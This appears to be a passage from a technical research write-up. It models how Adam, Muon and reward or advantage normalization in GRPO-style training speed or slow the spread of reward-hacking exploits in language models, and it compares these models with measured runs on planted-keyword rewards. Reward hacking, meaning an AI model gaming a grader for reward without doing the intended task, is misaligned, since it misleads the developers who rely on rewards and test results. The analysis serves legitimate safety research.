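Suppose the log-odds z is the only parameter in the coding example and honest attempts never pass. While the exploit is rare, each exploit response in a batch of N adds about 1/N to the gradient and the other responses add almost nothing, so a batch with K exploits has a gradient of about K/N.

On average K equals Np. For rare events, the average of K² is Np + (Np)². If v has had time to settle at the mean squared gradient, the expected step is

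η·Np/√(Np + (Np)²) = η√(Np/(1 + Np)).

The formula is a special case of a more general result. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) splits Adam's step into a direction, given by the sign of the gradient, and a size, which is roughly 1/√(1 + the gradient's relative variance). The relative variance of a rare exploit's count is 1/(Np).

When the exploit appears many times per batch, its log-odds rise by about η per step, whatever its share p. Because this rate is constant, the share grows logistically, so Adam restores the replicator curve that is lost with the plain gradient. When the exploit appears less than once per batch, its log-odds rise by about η√(Np) per step, and its share grows at a rate proportional to p^(3/2), the same power as in GRPO with very large groups.

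With N = 128, the factor is 0.75 at a 1% share and 0.34 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the exploit appears in about one batch in eight. Because v also averages over the batches without the exploit, √v is small, and each appearance moves the log-odds by about 2.6η in total. Under the plain gradient, each appearance moves the log-odds by the same amount however rare the exploit is.

At higher shares, the gradient of a batch is the exploit's fraction times the honest fraction, and the speed becomes approximately

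η/√(1 + (1 − 2p)²/(Np(1 − p))).

Integrating this gives the two Adam columns below. As before, the rate constant is 1 and only the exploit passes.

| | Logistic | Adam, N = 1,024 | Adam, N = 128 | GRPO, very large G | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 1% to 50% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 108 |
| Time from 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 94.9 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
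| Wait-to-rise ratio | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.35 | 3.57 |
| Cost of starting at 0.1% instead of 1% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 9.4 times |

With Adam, batch size affects the average growth rate, which it doesn't under the plain gradient. Going from 128 to 1,024 responses per batch doubles the growth rate of an exploit with a 0.1% share, because the estimate of its gradient is less noisy in the larger batch.

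The size of the reward gap Δ also doesn't affect the exploit's growth in this model. If some honest attempts pass, the exploit's advantage shrinks from 1 to about Δ, which shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, and Adam cancels that factor. Halving the exploit's reward advantage would therefore not slow its growth. A developer would have to eliminate or reverse the advantage.

The cancellation is less complete when failures are rare, because an exploit gets no advantage in a group where every response passes. For GRPO with groups of 8, 128 responses per batch and an exploit share of 1%, the factor is 0.75 at Δ = 1, 0.69 at Δ = 0.2 and 0.28 at Δ = 0.01. Reducing Δ from 1 to 0.01 therefore slows the exploit by a factor of less than 3, compared with 100 under the plain gradient.

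The natural gradient also gives logistic growth, because it divides by the Fisher information. Kingma and Ba describe Adam as a more conservative version that divides by the square root of an approximation to the Fisher information. This matches the sparse regime, where Adam cancels only half of the penalty on rare behaviors. In a large batch, v mainly reflects the average gradient rather than the sampling noise, so Adam divides the gradient by nearly its own size. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) found that variants of Adam performed about equally well with and without the variance-based part. It concludes that Adam is mainly sign descent with momentum, and sign descent moves a common exploit at constant speed.

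### When the second average lags behind

The results so far assume that v keeps up with the gradient. At the usual settings, m adapts about 100 times as fast as v, so a gradient that appears after a long quiet stretch meets a denominator that is still close to zero. If the new gradient is constant, the step after n batches is

η(1 − β₁ⁿ)/√(1 − β₂ⁿ).

With β₂ = 0.999, the first step is 3.2η. The steps grow to a peak of about 6.6η after about 12 batches, then slowly shrink toward η. Over the first 100 batches, the parameter moves as far as it would in roughly 470 batches with steps of η. With β₂ = 0.95, the peak is only about 1.1η.

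Kingma and Ba give 3.2 times the learning rate as an upper bound on the step. This is correct for one isolated gradient, but a run of gradients in the same direction pushes the step past the bound because the momentum builds up much faster than v, the running average of squared gradients.

The lag in v matters even when an exploit starts gradually. If batches are large and the log-odds would rise by 0.01 per step if v tracked the squared gradient without lag, the exploit would take 460 steps to go from 1% to 50%. If v instead starts at its equilibrium value for the 1% share and follows its actual update with β₂ = 0.999, the same rise takes only about 127 steps, ignoring momentum. The exploit takes about 100 steps to go from 1% to 10% and 89 to go from 10% to 90%, so the wait-to-rise ratio is 1.1, twice the logistic value.

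This happens because v averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, so it still mostly reflects the time when the exploit was rare. Adam keeps dividing by a small number while the gradient grows, which partly restores the accelerating growth of the plain law, at a higher speed. With β₂ = 0.95, the takeover needs about 400 steps and looks close to logistic. Shortening the averaging window by lowering β₂ therefore makes the takeover slower and less abrupt, provided the exploit has its own parameter.

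Reinforcement-learning researchers studied this problem in game-playing agents before it came up for language models. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson et al., 2024) derives the size of Adam's step after a gradient suddenly becomes k times as large. For very large k, the formula gives the same first step of about 3.2η. The paper argues that such jumps occur because each new batch of experience gives the optimizer a new objective.

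They measured much smaller jumps in PPO runs on Craftax-Classic, a survival game, where the gradient norm rose by about 29% after each new batch and then fell below its earlier average. By their formula, a permanent 29% rise would enlarge Adam's steps by at most about 27%. But these figures describe the gradient over the whole network, and the gradient could jump far more for the few parameters that control a new exploit.

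The fix, Adam-Rel, keeps both of Adam's moving averages but restarts the step counter t in the bias correction whenever the objective changes. This caps the step size after a large jump in the gradient and temporarily reduces it when there is no jump. PPO agents trained with Adam-Rel beat agents trained with ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. Resetting the averages as well made performance much worse, so the old gradient information was useful.

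Dohare, Lan and Mahmood had proposed a simpler change in 2023, setting β₁ equal to β₂, to address policy collapse, in which an agent that has learned a task loses its ability after further training. When the gradient jumps from zero to a constant value, the step after n updates is then η√(1 − βⁿ), which never exceeds η. Ellis and colleagues found no improvement over the default settings in either Craftax or Atari. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) criticizes the work by Dohare and colleagues for diagnosing the decline of PPO agents only as a performance collapse or an Adam problem, and looks for a cause in the network's internal representations.

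Ellis and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning practitioners often raise the constant in Adam's denominator from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and clip the gradient's norm before passing it to Adam. Both are cruder ways to reduce the response to a sudden large gradient.

### Sharing parameters with the task

In a real network, the parameters that produce an exploit also help produce legitimate behavior. Their gradients come from both, and Adam computes v from the sum.

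To see the effect, add a fluctuating task gradient with mean zero and root-mean-square size τ to the one-parameter model. Let g = Δp(1 − p) be the exploit's average gradient. Ignoring sampling noise in the exploit's count, the expected step is

ηg/√(g² + τ²).

If τ is much smaller than g, the step is the constant η. If τ is much larger, the step is ηg/τ, which is the plain gradient step with a different learning rate, so the growth law again contains the square and depends on the reward gap.

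The transition happens at fairly modest values of τ. With Δ = 1, the exploit's gradient peaks at 0.25, when its share is 50%. A task gradient one-fifth the size of this peak raises the wait-to-rise ratio from 0.55 to about 1.2. A task gradient equal to the peak raises it to 3.0, close to the plain gradient's 3.6. The task gradient can dominate v during the long period when the exploit is rare, even if the exploit's gradient eventually exceeds it.

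The same reasoning applies to many parameters. If task gradients set every vᵢ, the log-odds move at

dz/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)·Σ(∂z/∂θᵢ)²/√vᵢ.

This is the plain law for a network, with the sum in place of κ. The vᵢ can differ greatly between parameters without changing the shape of the curve, as long as they stay steady over time. Adam then amounts to a fixed rescaling, and an exploit that looks negligible for most of the run can still take over abruptly.

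### Comparing AdamW with plain gradient steps

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much Adam's scaling contributes to reinforcement learning in language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate. Most runs used GRPO on mathematics, with a batch size of 256 and about 270 steps. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD.

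The two optimizers performed about equally well. The table gives average scores across six mathematics and science benchmarks, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

RMSProp is roughly Adam without momentum, so the optimizers in the last two columns each keep one of Adam's two components. Neither component helped consistently. On programming tasks with a response limit of about 4,000 tokens, SGD's first-attempt solve rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than AdamW's. In a longer run of 500 steps on synthetic puzzles, SGD finished 0.6 to 1.5 points behind AdamW.

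Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW's √v across 430 million parameters in reinforcement learning and in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. At step 50 of training Qwen3-1.7B, the standard deviation of √v was about 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning (2.29 × 10⁻⁷ against 5.11 × 10⁻⁶). They take this as a sign that per-parameter learning rates matter less in reinforcement learning.

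Adam's scale invariance makes the comparison weaker than it looks. If reinforcement learning made every gradient 22 times smaller, the spread of √v would also be 22 times smaller, but Adam's steps would stay the same. Only the relative spread affects the steps, and it remained wide. Dividing AdamW's learning rate by √v gives an effective rate for each parameter. In a GRPO run on code, Mukherjee and colleagues found effective rates from about 0.1 to 100, most of them between 1 and 10.

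Mukherjee and colleagues also report how many parameters changed by more than 10⁻⁵ over a whole run. On mathematics, AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters in both Qwen models, while SGD changed 0.01% in the larger one and 0.06% in the smaller one. AdamW therefore changed roughly 150 to 870 times as many parameters. They suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. So AdamW differed from SGD by more than its learning rate, even though the two reached similar scores.

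None of this rules out the plain growth law, which allows the scaling to differ between parameters but requires it to be steady over time. A snapshot at step 50 can't show whether it was steady.

At the same step, the cosine between the momentum and the next gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the low value to the changing objective, which leaves old gradients pointing in directions that no longer fit the current policy.

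Ordinary sampling noise would have the same effect. If a constant average gradient made up 1% of the mean squared gradient and independent noise made up the rest, the cosine would be about 0.04. The measured value suggests that the persistent part was even smaller and that noise made up nearly all of v. Adam's constant-speed regime requires a persistent gradient that outweighs the noise.

For a rare exploit in a run like this, the plain law is therefore a better first guess than the logistic one. The estimate averages over 430 million parameters, so a small set that mainly affects an exploit could behave differently without noticeably changing the average. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure any exploit. A direct test would track √v during a takeover for the parameters that most influence the exploit's log-odds.

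Most values of √v in their figures lay between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, so the larger constant used in older reinforcement-learning code, 10⁻⁵, would dominate the denominator. Nearly every parameter would get the same effective learning rate of 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁵ = 0.1, the rate Mukherjee and colleagues chose for SGD. A developer who changes this setting could turn Adam into something close to SGD with momentum, and an exploit with its own parameters would lose the logistic growth that Adam gave it.

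### Longer momentum

*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) responds to the finding that momentum doesn't help by analyzing natural-gradient training on a simplified problem in which each response is a single option. With exact gradients, more momentum speeds up learning, up to a limit. With sampled gradients and a fixed β₁, the benefit shrinks faster than the noise as the learning rate falls, so at β₁ = 0.9 single runs with and without momentum become hard to tell apart.

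They conclude that β₁ should be much closer to 1. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B with AdamW, validation accuracy after 150 steps was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with β₁ = 0.9 and 46.1% with β₁ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. At the last setting, m is nearly the plain average of all gradients since the start of training. The gain weakens the claim that old gradients are useless. It fits the view that they are mainly noisy, because averaging helps most when noise is large.

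Such long momentum would dampen an exploit that appears late. Suppose a parameter's gradient is zero until the exploit appears at step 100, then stays constant. Ten steps later, Adam's step is about 2.1η with β₁ = 0.9 but only 0.3η with β₁ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, because the average still includes the 100 zeros. Long momentum would also delay the effect of fixing the grader. If the exploit's gradient had been positive for 100 steps and the fix reversed it at the same strength, the average would stay positive for another 100 steps.

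Wang and colleagues also cite Fontana and others (2026), who analyze how AdamW's momentum can keep changing the parameters after PPO's clip has taken effect.

### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, scales whole weight matrices instead of single parameters. Any matrix can be written as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon takes the momentum of a weight matrix, sets all the nonzero singular values to approximately 1, and uses the result as the update. Like Adam, it removes the gradient's overall scale from the update, but it has no second running average that could lag.

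If an exploit's gradient occupied a separate direction, Muon would make the update as large along that direction as along the strongest task direction, however small the gradient was. The exploit's log-odds would rise at a steady rate even while the task dominated the rest of the matrix, so Muon could favor rare exploits more than Adam does. But the exploit's direction has to be distinguishable from the noise, and Muon enlarges weak noise directions just as much.

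That second effect seems to be a real problem in reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) compares AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon called Pion on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. According to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), that paper attributes Muon's failures to treating directions that are mostly noise the same as the others. Pion suppresses the weak directions, which would presumably also hold back a rare exploit.

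Ruan and colleagues tested Muon in ALFWorld, a household simulation. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions, the success rate late in training was 0.290 with AdamW and 0.546 with Muon at its higher learning rate. But Muon's updates to the hidden weight matrices were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's, and when the researchers matched the size of the updates, Muon's advantage in late success disappeared. Muon's main benefit in these runs was that it tolerated larger steps, whereas AdamW lost nearly all its success at five times its usual learning rate.

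*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to fix bugs in software repositories. Success during training declined in several runs with Adam and kept rising with the paper's full method, which includes Muon. These experiments don't establish that long-horizon RL needs Muon, because the full method also changes how the trainer computes advantages, clips updates and penalizes long responses, and the published curves come from selected runs.

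Ruan and colleagues count a bug as fixed when the final code passes all the required tests. An exploit that passed those tests would also count as a fix, so the results can't show whether Muon speeds up real fixes more than it speeds up reward hacking.

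## Reward and advantage whitening across the batch

Whitening normalizes the rewards or advantages before the trainer computes gradients, while Adam rescales the gradients afterward. Whitening uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch of N responses, whereas GRPO computes a separate pair for each prompt. The difference from GRPO matters most when an exploit works on only some of the prompts.

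### Variants and defaults

Reward whitening subtracts the batch's mean reward from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Advantage whitening does the same to the advantages. In training from human feedback, PPO usually has a critic, a second network that predicts the reward for each prompt. This prediction already serves as a baseline, so whitening the advantages mainly sets their scale. Common PPO trainers offer reward whitening but leave it off by default, and some can instead divide rewards by a running standard deviation over many batches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that many PPO implementations compute these statistics on minibatches, where they can be noisy.

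*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the critic and relies on whitening. The basic version can work with a single response per prompt, so its only baseline is the batch mean. A second version, for reasoning and tool use, subtracts each prompt's group mean from the rewards, then divides by the standard deviation of the centered rewards across the batch.

One objection to GRPO's division is that a group's standard deviation is computed from the same few rewards it rescales, which biases the estimate. Whitening across a batch of 1,024 responses uses a nearly constant divisor, so the update keeps the direction of the plain gradient. Another objection is that GRPO's advantages become extremely large when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, but this can't happen with pass-or-fail rewards, where the largest possible advantage is √(G − 1), or 2.6 in a group of 8.

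At least two current training libraries still use group normalization by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* divides by the group's standard deviation unless the user selects the batch-wide one or turns scaling off, and EasyDeL has the same default.

### The growth law under a shared divisor

Let σ_B be the batch's standard deviation. Dividing the plain gradient by it gives

dp/dt = η(Δ/σ_B)[p(1 − p)]².

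If the batch standard deviation σ_B stays constant, whitening only changes the effective learning rate, and Adam cancels that change. Whitening can change the shape of the exploit's growth curve only if σ_B changes while the exploit takes over.

Batch whitening changes the exploit's growth a lot when the exploit works on every prompt. If honest attempts never pass, σ_B = √(p(1 − p)), which gives the same law as GRPO with very large groups. The takeover is then less abrupt, with a wait-to-rise ratio of about 1.35 even with only 8 or 16 responses per prompt, compared with 2.9 and 2.35 respectively under ordinary GRPO.

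If honest attempts pass half the time, the batch standard deviation σ_B barely changes while the exploit is rare, then shrinks as failures disappear. Under the plain gradient, the exploit rate takes 3.6 times as long to go from 90% to 99% as from 10% to 90%. With whitening, the two increases take about equally long. GRPO with small groups accelerates this late growth less because most of its groups no longer contain a failure.

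Dividing by σ_B scales every gradient in the batch equally, so Adam weakens the acceleration if σ_B falls slowly. But with the usual settings, Adam's average of squared gradients covers about 1,000 steps, longer than many reinforcement-learning runs, so much of the acceleration can remain. A running estimate of the reward scale also lags. When the exploit rate nears 100%, it still reflects the earlier, more varied rewards, so it enlarges the last updates less than an estimate from the current batch would.

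A constant scale does matter when the trainer penalizes divergence from a reference model in a separate term. For two behaviors, gradient ascent settles at log-odds of z_ref + Δ/(βσ_B), where z_ref is the log-odds under the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. With a reference share of 1%, Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the exploit would settle at 60% without scaling and at 99.6% with σ_B = 0.5. The basic version of REINFORCE++ avoids this shift by subtracting the penalty from the reward before whitening, so both are scaled by the same factor. Hugging Face's trainer omits the penalty by default, so the shift does not arise there.

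### An exploit that works on 10 prompts out of 100

Suppose a batch contains 100 prompts with many responses to each. An exploit works on 10 of the prompts, and honest attempts at those 10 never pass. On the other 90, honest attempts pass half the time. Let p be the exploit's share of responses to the 10 vulnerable prompts.

With whole-batch whitening, the mean reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1p. At p = 1%, the mean is 0.451 and the standard deviation is √(0.451 × 0.549) = 0.498, so an exploit response has an advantage of 0.549/0.498 = 1.10. Under group normalization, its advantage is √(0.99/0.01) = 9.95. The times in the table use a rate constant of 1 and count only responses to the vulnerable prompts.

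| | Group normalization, very large groups | Whole-batch whitening | Group mean, batch standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit's advantage at 1% share | 9.95 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Exploit's advantage at 50% share | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exploit's advantage at 95% share | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Time from 1% to 50% | 19.7 | 54 | 52 |
| Wait-to-rise ratio | 1.35 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The two batch-wide methods give very different advantages but almost the same growth. The average change in the exploit's log-odds depends on its advantage minus that of honest responses to the same prompts. This difference is 1/σ_B, or about 2, for both methods, whatever the exploit's share of responses. The 90 ordinary prompts supply most of the variance, so σ_B changes little as the exploit goes from rare to dominant. The exploit therefore follows the plain growth law at about twice the learning rate.

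Group normalization is about five times as strong at a 1% share, equally strong at 50%, and a little over twice as strong at 95%. Part of the early difference disappears at ordinary group sizes, because with groups of 16 the time for the share to grow from 1% to 50% is 32.6 instead of 19.7.

When prompts share a divisor, the exploit's growth also depends on unrelated tasks. If honest attempts on the other 90 prompts improve from 50% to 99% while the exploit is at 1%, the standard deviation of the centered rewards falls from 0.475 to about 0.1. The push toward the exploit becomes 4.8 times as large, although nothing has changed on the prompts where the exploit works. Under whole-batch whitening, it becomes only 1.6 times as large, because that standard deviation also includes the difference between solved and unsolved prompts. Adam would cancel part of either increase, and how much depends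 on how quickly the honest attempts improved.

### Easy and hard prompts without a baseline of their own

On a prompt where every response passes, subtracting the group mean makes all the advantages zero, while subtracting the batch mean gives every response, honest or exploit, the same positive advantage, about 1.1 in the example. The effects of these positive advantages on the exploit's log-odds cancel on average. If the exploit makes up 1% of 100 responses, the one exploit response raises its log-odds by 0.99 × 1.1η, and the 99 honest responses each lower them by 0.01 × 1.1η. The batch mean still adds noise, because the exploit gains in batches where it appears and loses a little in the others.

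When the trainer makes several updates per batch, clipping can turn some of that noise into a drift, because it cuts off gains for rare tokens sooner than for common ones. A positive offset would then favor behavior that is already common on the prompt.

On the vulnerable prompts, the offset is negative at first. Failing honest responses have an advantage of −0.91 even in groups that contain no exploit, where GRPO would give them an advantage of zero. In a model with a single log-odds parameter, failing honest responses supply 45% of the expected push toward the exploit when it makes up 1% of responses, compared with 1% when the baseline is the group mean. The total push is nearly the same with either baseline, but with whitening it depends less on sampling the exploit. A real network can respond in many ways, so much of the probability taken from one failed attempt would go to other failing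 attempts rather than to the exploit.

### Small rewards added to the main one

Trainers often add rewards for format or length to the reward for a correct answer. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on a model that translates music into programs, notes that when the trainer normalizes only the sum, the components with the highest variance can dominate the advantage. A minor reward can therefore dominate once the main one stops varying.

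Suppose half the responses earn a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. In a group where every answer is correct, group normalization gives responses with the bonus an advantage of +1 and those without it −1. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.5 instead makes these advantages +0.01 and −0.01. Even when 99.9% of answers across the batch are correct, the advantages are only about ±0.16. They reach ±1 when every answer in the batch is correct or every answer is wrong.

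A batch-wide divisor therefore gives some protection against the failure in Wang's household experiments, where a tiny prediction reward became the main signal in groups where every attempt failed the task. It helps least early in training on a very hard task, when nearly the whole batch fails, and after the model has mastered the task.

Enlarging a small reward can also be useful. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, 76% of responses had the right format after GRPO training. Without the division by the standard deviation, 0% did, though average accuracy was only about a point lower. The division gave the smaller reward enough weight for the model to learn it, and it would do the same for an exploit of that reward.

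The paper's own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then whitens the sum across the batch. It raised correct formatting to 81% and accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. The final whitening step does not undo the enlargement, because GDPO has already put the rewards on the same scale within each group.

In another experiment, mathematics models received a reward for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness reward dipped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses to AIME problems exceeded the limit.

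Normalization partly explains why the length reward's weight made little difference under GRPO. If a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. But GDPO applies the weight after normalizing within the group, and the weight made little difference there either. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. They then gave it only for correct answers, which had more effect than adjusting its weight. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, though more responses were overlong.

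### Comparisons of accuracy

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods in one training framework. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each batch had 128 prompts with 8 responses per prompt, and the training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. The paper reports results as accuracy curves on six benchmarks rather than tables of final scores.

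Group normalization worked reliably at every reward scale, while whole-batch whitening improved more steadily when the rewards were larger. The whitening result is puzzling because multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the whitened advantages unchanged, and the listed settings include no divergence penalty whose relative strength could change with reward scale. Some other part of the setup, or chance, probably produced the difference.

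A test that removed the division by the standard deviation fits the growth law better. On easy problems, the models soon gave mostly correct answers, the standard deviation of the rewards dropped, and training became unstable. Removing the division fixed the instability. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high, and removing the division made little difference. An exploit that works on every prompt would make rewards uniform in the same way as mostly correct answers do.

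For the base models, whitening worked best with a group mean and a batch-wide standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues combined this with a loss that weights every token equally and got higher average accuracy than with GRPO or DAPO.

Differences were smaller in larger runs. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the reasoning model of the same name, compares minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization, and finds no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, that the three choices performed similarly for a model with 8 billion parameters. They chose the batch-wide standard deviation because it was marginally better, and kept it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues cite this as confirmation of their method, which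 somewhat overstates a small difference.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues, who proposed SignBalance, compared it with REINFORCE++ and GRPO, changing only the advantage estimator. SignBalance raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.6 points over the untrained model. REINFORCE++ and GRPO each raised it by 1.2 points, to 34.22% and 34.24% respectively.

These ties are weak evidence about exploits. In the 100-prompt example, an exploit that grows from 1% to 10% on its ten prompts raises the batch's average reward by only 0.009. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error on a run's final pass rate at ±0.02, and the exploit would have to exceed a 20% share on those ten prompts to change the average by that much. Two methods could therefore have matching accuracy curves even if the exploit spread several times as fast under one of them.

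The experiments by Hu and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring an exploit. When they trained a chat model against a learned reward model, GRPO's reward rose quickly along with its divergence from the starting model, which they interpret as reward hacking. But they didn't identify a wrongly rewarded behavior, and GRPO and REINFORCE++ penalize divergence differently. GRPO scored 46.8 on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, and REINFORCE++ scored 46.7.

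They also trained on just 30 competition problems, few enough for a model to memorize the answers. GRPO reached 95% on those problems within a few steps, while REINFORCE++ reached 71%. On the following year's competition, GRPO solved 0% and REINFORCE++ 2.5%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. Memorization earns reward without the intended reasoning, so GRPO's faster rise is consistent with group normalization giving extra weight to rare successes on hard prompts. Without a count of memorized answers, we can't tell how much of the rise came from memorization or how memorization grew during training.

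## Measured takeovers in reward-hacking runs

Accuracy curves can hide an exploit's growth, so testing the growth laws requires runs in which researchers counted how often the exploit occurred. Several groups published such runs in 2025 and 2026, and most of their results fall between logistic growth and the growth expected under the plain policy gradient.

### Planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is the most direct test of how an exploit's starting share affects the time it takes to take over. Prime Intellect asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Each run rewarded a different word, used batches of 128 responses and lasted 100 steps.

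The table compares the measured times with four growth laws. Each law is scaled to match the 11 steps of the "forgotten" run, so only the other rows test it.

| Planted word | Starting share | Measured steps to 50% | Logistic | Adam, N = 128 | 3/2-power law | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 19 | 27 | 47 |
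| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 27 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 30 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 36 | 88 | 431 |

The 3/2-power law describes GRPO with very large groups when only the exploit earns the reward. The Adam column assumes that the exploit has its own parameter. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended, so it was probably only a few steps short of 50%.

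The "copper" run took 4.1 times as long as the "forgotten" run. The predicted ratio is 2.3 for logistic growth, 5.7 for the 3/2-power law, about 13 for GRPO with groups of 16 and a fixed learning rate, and 20 for the plain gradient.

No single growth law fits every row. The two most common words match logistic growth almost exactly, with log-odds rising by an average of 0.22 per step in one run and 0.23 in the other. The average was only 0.12 to 0.13 for "ocean" and "copper", and about 0.06 for "Tuesday". The slowdown begins at a share somewhere between 1.56% and 0.47%. Adam's constant speed should start to fail at about one exploit per batch, which is a share of 0.78% in a batch of 128. That is within the observed range, but the slowdown is larger than Adam's law predicts.

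Prime Intellect attributes the extra delay to an early search phase, but waiting for the word to appear can't explain much of it. At a 0.31% share, about a third of batches contain the word, so the first success should come within about three steps, and at 0.16% it should come within five or six. If the starting shares are right, most of the delay came after the first success, while reinforcement was still weak.

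The starting shares may well be wrong, though. They are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted each word in 640 stories. The figure for "Tuesday" would then come from one story, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.004% to 0.87%, and the figure for "copper" from two, with an interval of 0.04% to 1.1%. If the true share for "Tuesday" were 0.12%, the 3/2-power law would fit that run.

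EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a better way to measure rates this low. Its researchers write the opening of an exploit-related chain of thought and let the model finish it. They then combine the probability that the model would have written that opening itself with the rate at which the opening leads to an exploit.

Each word also had only one run, and the words differ in more than frequency. Training on "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10. Training on "copper" changed almost nothing else, because copper keys and copper-colored leaves already fit a forest setting. "Tuesday" may have been slow partly because the model also had to learn a new type of story.

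These runs also can't show which part of the trainer shaped the curves. Prime Intellect's post describes the advantage as a comparison with the group average and gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. It doesn't name the loss or the optimizer, give the group size, or specify whether the trainer divided by the standard deviation.

### Competition from the task

Another set of runs used a writing task with explicit rules, such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted sum of a score for following the rules and a hidden score for using the word "silver". Changing how the rules were scored changed the time of the takeover by a factor of two.

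| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | Near 0 throughout | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit took over earliest where nearly every response got the same task score, because the task was either impossible or trivial. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the task and the exploit, with the task supplying most of the gradient while the model can still improve at it.

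This kind of competition occurs only if something rescales the gradient. If the word doesn't affect the task score, its reward gap equals its weight w in every row, and the plain gradient would amplify it equally fast in all of them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the rates differ, because w cancels out when only the word varies, while variation in the task score enlarges the divisor and slows the word's growth.

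Suppose w is 0.2 and 1% of responses contain the word. In a large group, the word's effective gap is 10 if the task score is constant and 2.4 if the task score has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group. Task score variation also weakens the word's effect under Adam, because task gradients enlarge Adam's denominator. The "silver" runs are therefore indirect evidence that the trainer used group normalization, Adam or both.

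That evidence is noisy. In a separate comparison of system prompts, the exploit took over at step 64 in the run without a prompt, which seems to have had the same settings as the run where it took over at step 58. The difference between steps 38 and 77 is probably real, but the one between steps 47 and 51 may not be.

Another run added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. Using the word now lowered the model's task score, so the reward gap was smaller, yet the exploit did better. The rule was hard to satisfy and kept the task score from improving. A smaller gap should slow an exploit under the plain gradient, but a trainer that rescales the gradient can more than offset this.

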